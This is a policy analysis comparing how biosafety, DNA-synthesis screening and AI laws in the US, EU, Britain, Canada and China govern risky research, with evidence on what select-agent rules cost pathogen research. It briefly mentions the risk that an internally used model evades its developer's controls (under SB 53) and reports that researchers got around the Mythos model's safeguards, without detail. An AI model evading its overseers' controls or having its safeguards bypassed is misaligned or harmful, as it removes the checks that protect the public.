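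Guidance could fix these contradictions fairly easily. It could also narrow the broader terms with worked examples, for instance by clarifying whether routine tests of a vaccine against new flu variants count as making the vaccine less effective. Gronvall's prediction that the policy will broadly discourage research is harder to assess. It may be right even if officials apply the policy leniently, because researchers must choose projects before they know how lenient officials will be.

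### Local biosafety committees

The virologist may also need approval from her university's biosafety committee, the IBC. The current NIH Guidelines require this only for work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. Her work with the synthetic viral gene is therefore covered, but her tests on natural H5N1 samples are not, even though the natural virus is far more dangerous. Many universities ask their committees to review natural pathogens anyway.

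NIH proposed to change this in August 2026. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy on biohazard research that would replace the Guidelines, which date from the 1970s. The policy would cover natural pathogens that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease). Its reach over work that NIH does not fund would not change.

The draft would also remove some requirements. NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules, and the main differences are these:

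| | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Engineered or synthetic genetic material | Engineered organisms, natural human pathogens, toxins and prions |
| Genetically modified plants | Some experiments need committee approval, others only notice | Not covered |
| Low-risk experiments | No delegated review | One member or a small group can approve certain kinds |
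| Gene transfer into patients | Committee approves every trial | Committee approves trials of products that can shed, replicate or integrate, or that need riskier handling |
| Weaker containment | NIH approves every reduction | NIH approves first requests for the more dangerous pathogens, and committees decide the rest |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's public website |

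This tiered review seems a reasonable trade-off. Full committee review adds little to an experiment with a well-understood cell line, and the members could spend that time on dangerous natural pathogens. Institutions would also stop sending NIH an updated list of committee members each year and instead give a written assurance of compliance that lasts four years.

The effect on the total workload is less certain. A university with many laboratories that study natural pathogens could have more projects to review than before, and it would have to use NIH's templates for minutes and incident reports. Institutions would no longer report all minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to publish them. Publication should help other laboratories learn from mistakes, but it could also discourage staff from reporting accidents if they expect every animal bite to be reported in the news.

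The comment period on the proposed rules closed on October 19, 2026, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. The existing Guidelines will therefore apply well into 2027.

### Buying synthetic DNA

The virologist will probably order her synthetic gene from a company. The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which the White House released on November 5, 2026, will limit her to certified suppliers. It also covers RNA and the benchtop synthesizers that make DNA inside the laboratory.

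*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains how the system will operate. A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, to a screening service, which compares the order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier must also verify the customer's identity and keep records for at least eight years. Screening services will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

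The virologist's order might well be flagged, since the gene comes from a dangerous virus. The supplier should be able to confirm that she works at a registered laboratory, so the order would probably go through after some extra questions. Nobody at the company will judge whether her experiment is a good idea.

ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that the government had already made buying from suitable suppliers a condition of life-science funding in 2024. A presidential order in May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace that framework. Some accounts therefore exaggerate how new the current policy is. For example, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese digest of reporting in *Science*, describes it as making a voluntary practice mandatory. The more important change is in who checks the suppliers. As CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid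 Synthesis Screening* explains, the older system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening services and verify that the services meet them, while the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers.

According to NTI, NIST will also try to get dangerous orders past the screening. This is a much better test than asking a company whether its system works. Benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties resemble those in the July policy.

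王 reports several experts' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy as a way to make misuse harder, but thought that exempting pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from screening left a loophole. Gronvall pointed out that the rules for synthesizers apply only to new machines, so the many already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to. She also noted that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford considered verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money.

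The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and may be able to undercut competitors that do. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier in the American market, and reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation. Their support makes economic sense, because a universal rule would impose the same cost on their less careful rivals. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress.

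### Countries whose laws also bind private laboratories

The American biosafety system covers universities thoroughly but leaves out many companies. Canada, Britain and China all have biosafety laws that apply to a laboratory regardless of who funds it.

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 prohibits anyone from knowingly handling or storing a listed human pathogen or toxin without a licence, with some exemptions. The law covers far more than the American select agent rules, including fairly common causes of disease such as salmonella. People who work with the most security-sensitive agents also need a security clearance. To get a research licence, an organisation must have a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks across its projects. The government approves the organisation and its plan, but leaves it most decisions about individual experiments. The virologist's university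 would need a licence that covered H5N1, but she would not have to send each new study to a national committee.

British requirements depend more on the particular work. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must assess the risk of any work with genetically modified microbes and place it in one of four classes. The lowest class requires little more than notification of the premises. For the two highest classes, the laboratory must wait for the regulator's consent. The regulator generally has 90 days to decide when the premises are new to such work, and 45 days when they already have consent for it, so a laboratory that has passed a thorough check before gets a faster answer. The American 90-day target is the same for new and established laboratories. The British regulations, like the NIH Guidelines, cover modified organisms. Separate rules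 on hazardous substances cover natural pathogens, and a 2001 anti-terrorism law requires laboratories to tell the government before they keep certain dangerous ones.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only an organisation legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk work, and it must obtain approval or file a record with the authorities, depending on the activity. It must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. Experiments with highly pathogenic microbes need approval from health or agriculture officials at provincial level or above, and individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories.

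In all three countries, the law would still apply to the virologist if she left her university for a company. In the United States, she could avoid much of it by moving to a company with no federal money. Under the select agent rules, the company would still have to register its laboratory to hold H5N1 and might need approval for an experiment on drug resistance. But if she worked with seasonal flu instead, no federal biosafety law would require anyone outside the company to review her experiment before she began.

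## Which AI research must already be reviewed?

No federal law requires an American AI company to get outside approval before it begins an experiment, even if it is training a frontier model. A private laboratory that works with seasonal flu is in much the same position. Most AI law applies when a company releases a model, when someone uses it for a sensitive purpose, or when its training passes a compute threshold. China is the main exception because its rules require a committee to approve some AI research in advance.

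Some AI research needs approval because it involves human subjects. A federally funded American study of whether chatbots change people's political opinions would normally go to an institutional review board (IRB). The same researchers wouldn't need the board's approval to test whether the chatbot could plan a cyberattack, as long as they used no volunteers.

### Europe's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts purely scientific work and research before release, but the two exemptions end at different points. The second can end without a sale, because it stops applying once a system enters service. That happens when the developer first supplies the system to a user, or starts using it in-house, for its intended purpose.

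Suppose a doctoral student in Germany builds a program that ranks job applications to find out whether such programs discriminate. The Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. While she experiments in her laboratory or shares the program with an academic collaborator, the scientific exemption should cover her work. If a recruitment company joins the project and hopes to sell an improved version, science is no longer the project's sole purpose. The second exemption would still cover the work, but only until the program is released.

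She then publishes a paper and puts the program online so that others can check her results. Wernick and Meding think this step may end her protection, even though she charges nothing. They note that a demonstration on a website could also count as an AI system under the Act. The Act's separate exemption for open-source software wouldn't help her, because it doesn't cover high-risk systems.

Without an exemption, the student would have to manage the program's risks throughout its life, document her data and keep the program accurate and secure. Those demands are reasonable for a company that sells recruitment software, but a student who has graduated is unlikely to maintain an old research program. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million, although legislators aimed them mainly at companies. She has some time to prepare, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed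 the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

Wernick and Meding want legislators to clarify the exemptions, but they accept that a very generous reading would let companies avoid the Act. A company could publish a commercially valuable model alongside a paper and call the release research. Any rule that protects the student will need to distinguish the student from such a company by something other than the price of the download.

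A company that provides a general-purpose model has separate duties, most of which begin when it places the model on the EU market. It must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

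A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends, but it doesn't have to wait for permission to continue. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to evaluate their models at chosen points during development, though they can do much of the evaluation themselves. Pistillo's work on internal deployment found that it is unclear how far the Act applies to a finished model that a company keeps for its own use.

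### California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI models that other states have used as templates. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

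SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must publish a report on each new model before or at its release, and those above the revenue threshold must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident threatens someone's life.

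*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that RAISE has the same main elements: a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risks, and publication. RAISE allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws define catastrophe narrowly, as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation.

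SB 53 covers models that a company uses only in-house. The safety framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model will evade the company's controls there. Large developers must also send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's legislators rewrote RAISE to follow SB 53 closely, and it appears to cover internal use in much the same way.

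This is more than the AI Act clearly requires, but it isn't mandatory review, because the company assesses its own model, decides whether to go ahead, and tells the state later. A state official who found a summary alarming could ask questions, but neither law lets the official stop the research. The duty also concerns the use of a model, so the state learns little from it about experiments still being planned.

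Several stronger proposals did not become law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and RAISE lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. In 2026, however, Illinois made outside audits compulsory with SB 315. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law generally resemble what the large companies already do.

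### The federal government in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to most AI regulation. Its position shifted in April, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might vet new models "just like an FDA drug".

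In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, does the testing under voluntary agreements, and it already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

An executive order was to follow the same month, but Trump withdrew the draft hours before the signing ceremony. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to concern that the order would slow American companies in their competition with China. He signed a revised version on June 2. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, compared with 90 in the draft. The National Security Agency is to work with several other agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which will be used to decide which models qualify.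 Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

Just Security argues that the administration should have made the system binding, because a voluntary one can't restrain a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. It also argues that hacking is a good place to start, because testers can check objectively whether a model has exploited a software flaw. This is a fairly strong argument for testing finished models, but a weaker one for reviewing a proposed training run, when there is no model yet to test.

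On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for Mythos and a related model, Fable. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and that the government had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. CSIS says the directive barred access by anyone who was not a US citizen. A company can't easily check the citizenship of everyone who uses a public chatbot, which is probably why Anthropic withdrew the models from American users too. It restored them on July 1.

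OpenAI was the next company to release a major model, introducing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26. It said the government had asked it to limit the launch and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework the June order had called for, but didn't publish it.

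The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its customers. The think tank worries that a president could use secret approvals to favour allies or punish opponents, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

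The argument seems broadly right about the release of the most capable models, since two leading developers could not sell theirs freely until officials agreed. The delays were short, at 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. But an ordinary licensing system would have a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. The companies had none of these, so a developer that wants to comply has to guess what officials will object to.

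The system has much less effect on research. The June order concerns access to models before release, and OpenAI could train GPT-5.6 and use it internally without seeking approval. Export controls could in principle restrict research more. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export even within the United States, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A longer dispute might therefore have forced a company to bar some of its scientists from using its best model.

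### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create clearer powers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. Each group must also meet the duties of the groups above it in the table. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

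| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at release, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report on risks from internal use every three months |
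| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety continuously |

Under the registration rule, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering, but registration would not amount to a licence to do research. The company would only have to pay a fee and give its addresses, owners and contacts. It would not have to describe the model, and the text gives officials no power to reject a registration because the research looks dangerous.

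The outside bodies would be federally licensed and independent of the AI industry. They would see the company's unredacted records, assess its models, including those it uses only in-house, and report to the government at least every six months. If one of them concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then order the company to stop developing, using or selling the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

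The bill would give the government an explicit way to halt research inside a private company, but only after somebody noticed a danger. Most projects could start without delay, but it would miss a training run whose danger appeared suddenly, or a model stolen before the assessors' next visit.

The assessors would apply an odd standard. They would accept a company's precautions if these ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits and had a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass, even if a precaution costing $1 million could have halved the risk. Regulators could correct this by setting minimum requirements, but it would be better for assessors to check whether each further precaution was worth its cost.

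The bill also leaves a gap in oversight of the most secretive research. A developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing and trained a powerful model in private would not need a safety framework, an audit or quarterly reports. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the secretary could still issue an emergency order, but officials would have few ways to learn that an order was needed.

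The compute threshold could become another gap, because regulators could raise it but not lower it. Raising it would spare companies needless paperwork as computing gets cheaper. But developers also learn to build equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold.

Employees could report a safety incident confidentially to the government. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the sponsors dropped their earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so a company could fire an employee who came forward. This matters especially for unreleased models, because employees may be the only people who know what a model has done.

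The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the main targets. The June draft was broader in one respect, since it would have overridden for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not then repeat its June action on those grounds, though it might find another justification, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military.

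A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, more closely resembles drug approval. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Like most of the American proposals, the bill would check the finished model.

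### China's ethics committees

China has the closest existing equivalent to an IRB for AI. Its Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on December 1, 2023. The measures apply to research on people and laboratory animals, and to other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Both universities and companies must comply, regardless of who funds the research.

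An organisation that does AI research in ethically sensitive areas must have a review committee. The committee needs at least seven members, including scientific peers, experts in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. Researchers can't begin a project the rules cover until the committee approves it. Approval takes a two-thirds vote of the members present, though two members can decide a minimal-risk case.

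In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments published more detailed rules for AI. These seem to require an ethics committee only where the research is sensitive, because they refer back to the 2023 measures, which set that condition. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which translates the new rules, describes committees as compulsory for every organisation that develops AI, which seems too broad. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an official service centre, and an independent researcher must do so.

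Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to develop an AI companion for lonely elderly people. Its application has to describe the algorithm, the sources of data, the planned tests and the expected users, and include an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. The committee considers whether the research has social value and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits. It also checks whether the system discriminates, protects privacy and lets users control it, and how well the company can explain and trace the system's decisions. The committee should decide within 30 days, but can take longer over a complex case.

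Some projects then need a second review. The government's list has three entries:

1. systems that integrate people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
2. models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

The companion might well come under the first. If so, officials would convene at least five outside experts to examine the committee's decision, and would normally respond within another 30 days. The company could wait about two months if both reviews finished on time, and longer if the committee asked for more documents. After approval, the committee would check the project at least every six months and could suspend it. In an emergency, the whole process should take no more than 72 hours.

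This is mandatory review of research in the full sense, but the list focuses on different dangers than the American and European rules do. It has no compute threshold, so a very large training run might not go to the government's experts, even though a small experiment in persuasion could. It also doesn't mention models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

The rules are also partly intended for political control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the August 2025 draft of the rules, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET's summary, the committees must confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee could therefore reject a project that posed no physical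 danger. A Western government could copy the procedure without adopting this political aim.

Article 26 could exempt many of the best-known models from the second review. Chinese law already requires companies to register many generative AI services with the authorities. If a project's registration or approval process includes ethical requirements, it may not need review by the government's experts. The companion's developer would still need its own committee's approval before starting, but the government might not check the project until the company prepared to offer the service to the public.

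The committees' independence is another weak point. The company appoints and funds the committee that reviews its work, as an American university does with its IRB. The rules require the company to let the committee work independently, and members must withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest. A service centre also can't conduct both reviews of the same project. Even so, members may be reluctant to block the company's most valuable product.

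It is hard to tell how strictly anyone applies these rules. In December 2024, the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau published guidelines that explicitly cover AI research and development (*重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*), so at least some local officials have tried to put the 2023 measures into practice. In May 2026, the industry ministry started a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme is meant to find practical ways to run the new system, which suggests that many details were still unsettled a month after the rules took effect.

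China does not appear to have published how many AI projects its committees have reviewed, changed or refused, or how long the decisions took. Outsiders can't tell from the rules alone whether the committees stop dangerous research or approve everything. The pilot is also meant to produce technical standards and a database of ethical risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). If officials publish the database, it may give outsiders their first real evidence of what the committees do.

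## What did stricter rules do to research on dangerous pathogens?

American research on anthrax and Ebola provides the longest record of how binding rules affect a field. Until 2001, a laboratory had to register with the government only if it sent or received a pathogen or toxin on the government's select agent list. That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had neither sent nor received samples since 1997 had never needed to register. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee that proposed the original rules, recounts this history in *Pathogen Security*.

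Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required every laboratory holding a select agent to register and everyone with access to one to pass an FBI check. These laws mostly require vetting of people and places, so their effects are better evidence of the burden of security than of the burden of having a committee judge each proposal.

### Papers, people and money

Dias and colleagues published the main study of these laws in 2010. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, leaving out review articles and other papers that the rules could not have affected. They also traced which institutions wrote papers together and used two databases of federal grants to work out the research's funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

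Under the laws, the number of papers published each year rose markedly, more scientists wrote them, and the work spread to more institutions. Critics had expected the field to shrink or to retreat into a few well-guarded institutions. New researchers joined faster than the extra funding alone would explain, but many soon left. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who had finished their degrees. Researchers studying *Klebsiella* showed no such turnover.

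Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola research but shrank for the part of anthrax research that didn't use live, virulent bacteria. The rules should have affected that part least, so either something else caused the decline or foreign partners had become wary of the whole subject.

The bad news was about money. Each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers after 2002 than before.

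| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall | Fall relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | |

In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant quotes Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, as saying that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. These figures include a general rise in the cost per paper, which also occurred in *Klebsiella* research without any new security rules. If anthrax research had followed the *Klebsiella* trend, a million dollars would have paid for about 11 papers after 2002, but it paid for only three. For Ebola, it would have paid for about nine, but it paid for six.

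Even the adjusted figures are rough. The published averages are rounded to whole numbers, so a "3" could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Because of rounding alone, the relative fall for anthrax could be between threefold and fivefold.

### Why the laws may not be to blame

The new laws coincided with a sharp rise in biodefence funding, which can lower the number of papers per dollar on its own. Suppose a field's annual funding rises from $10 million to $100 million, and its output rises from 170 papers a year to 300. The field publishes more, but its papers per million dollars fall from 17 to three. New groups have to hire staff, buy equipment and learn to handle the organism before they can publish, and the best ideas probably had funding already.

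Some of the money also went to different work. Nobody can ethically infect volunteers with Ebola to test a vaccine, so the FDA accepts evidence from animals instead. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes such studies in a maximum-containment laboratory. In a study of 24 to 30 monkeys, a team of four to six people needs a whole day to take and process one round of blood samples. The team may observe the animals for 45 days before the laboratory work begins. A study like this might produce one paper for money that could pay for several about a bacterial protein, but producing fewer papers doesn't make it less valuable.

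Morse raises both the change in the type of research and the cost of animal work, and adds that universities had begun to make scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. The comparison with *Klebsiella* should control for the salary change, since the same universities employ both groups of scientists. It can't control for the use of monkeys or the funding surge, because *Klebsiella* research had neither. Morse worked for the agency that helps run the select agent programme and so had some reason to defend it, but these objections seem right.

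Anthrax and Ebola came under the same laws, yet the relative fall was much larger for anthrax, which is another reason for doubt. Ebola researchers may have had less to change because they already worked in heavily protected laboratories. But the letters contained anthrax, and a larger increase in funding for anthrax research would produce the same pattern.

The surge also means that the rise in output after 2002 isn't reliable evidence that the laws did little harm, because output might have risen much more without the paperwork. Given the time and equipment that scientists say the laws required, they almost certainly made research on these organisms more expensive. For anthrax, the cost increase was probably well below 3.7-fold, but the data can't show how far below.

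### What scientists say the rules cost them

Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that in 1998 she needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, a new employee needed six to nine months to enter even the next level down, where training starts. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier, whose body had gone to a German institute for study.

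The law accounts for only part of such delays. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the FBI check required by the select agent rules takes one to a few months for a US citizen. Some institutions add a much deeper investigation, and Shurtleff and colleagues found that background checks took anywhere from 3 to 24 months. Hensley pointed out that the Army's rules went beyond the federal ones.

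Much of the slowness inside the laboratory comes from safety precautions rather than from security laws, and a sensible scientist would want most of these precautions even if no law required them. Researchers who work with Ebola wear an inflated suit attached to an air hose. Getting in takes at least 15 minutes and getting out about 20, and changing the suit's gloves and testing it for leaks can add half an hour. Tissue from an infected animal usually has to sit in formalin for 21 days before anyone may take it out.

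Berger and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers, public health laboratories and companies about the select agent rules, including a 2012 update that tightened security for the most dangerous agents. Vetting staff under the update could cost more than $2,000 a person. Institutions' efforts to avoid such costs had larger effects. Many limited the number of people with access, and several ended or cut back programmes for visiting scientists. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay someone for months who wasn't yet allowed to handle the samples. This problem was worse because laboratories can carry over only part of their grant money from one year to the next.

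Other institutions gave up select agents altogether, and security costs were a major factor in many of these decisions. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories had particular trouble because their buildings averaged about 40 years old and staff shared open rooms, so nearly everyone would have needed vetting. At least one large drug company closed its own laboratories and paid contractors to do the work. The contractors raised their fees to cover security costs, and the government, which funds most of this research, ended up paying for the security it required.

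A rule can also require more work than its text suggests. In 2015, investigators found that Defense Department laboratories had been sending out anthrax samples that might still have been alive. The programme responded in 2017 by requiring each laboratory to validate its method of killing select agents. In practice, laboratories had to repeat old validation experiments because inspectors could ask for the data, though the rule did not explicitly require them to.

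Berger and colleagues didn't try to estimate how common any of these problems were, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Registration figures do suggest that the field has shrunk, though. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and about 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012. The Congressional Research Service's figures for 2023 are 226 entities and 8,599 people. Some of the decline could come from mergers, changes to the list of agents or the end of the funding surge. The decline might even improve safety, since fewer people now have access to the most dangerous pathogens.

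Scientists can find the rules burdensome and still support regulation. In surveys that Morse cites, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said in 2004 and 2005 that they had used research money for security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. But in a later survey, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system.

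### The French rules

France chose stricter rules and backed them with criminal penalties, which now reach seven years in prison and a fine of €750,000. Goossens (2024), in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, gives a personal account of working under them. Laboratories must declare, track and lock away any sample that may contain a stretch of anthrax DNA longer than 500 base pairs, even though a fragment of that length can't infect anyone. At first, officials could even apply the rules to an ordinary molecule found in every living cell if it had come from anthrax bacteria, but they soon dropped this interpretation.

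Many French laboratories didn't want to deal with the tracking, and some destroyed their collections. Goossens thinks it is easier to develop a human anthrax vaccine elsewhere in Europe than in France. The Institut Pasteur, which produced anthrax vaccines for livestock until the early 1970s, ended its anthrax research in 2015, but Goossens does not attribute that decision to the rules.

He also suggests a way around them, which is to use spores of *Bacillus cereus*, a less dangerous close relative of the anthrax bacterium. These worked almost as well in his laboratory's vaccine experiments. A rule that leads researchers to use such a substitute does some good, provided the results still apply to anthrax.

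### The pause of 2014

The select agent rules made scientists wait and fill in forms, but a registered laboratory could continue its research. The US government has twice gone further and halted gain-of-function projects while it decided how to regulate them.

On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop until the government had assessed the risks, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The request also covered privately funded researchers, who could ignore it. NIH's definition of the affected research, quoted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, covered studies that make one of these viruses more harmful or help it spread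 between mammals through respiratory droplets. Newsday reported that scientists could usually continue to study natural strains.

KPBS reported that the pause initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH later exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government adopted a system of national review. At least two of the remaining projects, the bird-flu studies described earlier, returned through that system in 2019. The others are harder to trace. Their grants may have expired, or the researchers may have dropped the disputed experiments and carried on with the rest.

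The pause affected few projects, but it lasted 38 months.

### The suspension since 2025

The second halt began with a presidential order in May 2025. NIH (2025) told grant holders in June that it would terminate dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern and suspend the rest. Treatment Action Group (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. In September 2026, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu gave similar figures (40 projects, about half on tuberculosis) and reported that the projects were still on hold. Some studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

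Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics, because it spreads slowly, is treatable, and already kills more than a million people a year. NIH flagged twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group replies that most of the studies examined how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, and that some aimed to weaken it. The group advocates for this research, but NIH's own scientists seem to have agreed with it in many cases. The group's statement cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers had considered safe.

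NIH doesn't dispute that Memoli overruled its staff. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency says that its staff identified projects that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. The agency wanted them to halt every project that might qualify, including those they had reviewed and ruled out.

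Suspending all the candidate projects can make sense if officials suspect that a few are very dangerous but have no agreed way to identify them, because only a full halt is certain to stop the dangerous ones. It makes most sense when the halt is short. But the government had expected to have new rules in 2025 and approved them only in July 2026, and the suspension has continued since.

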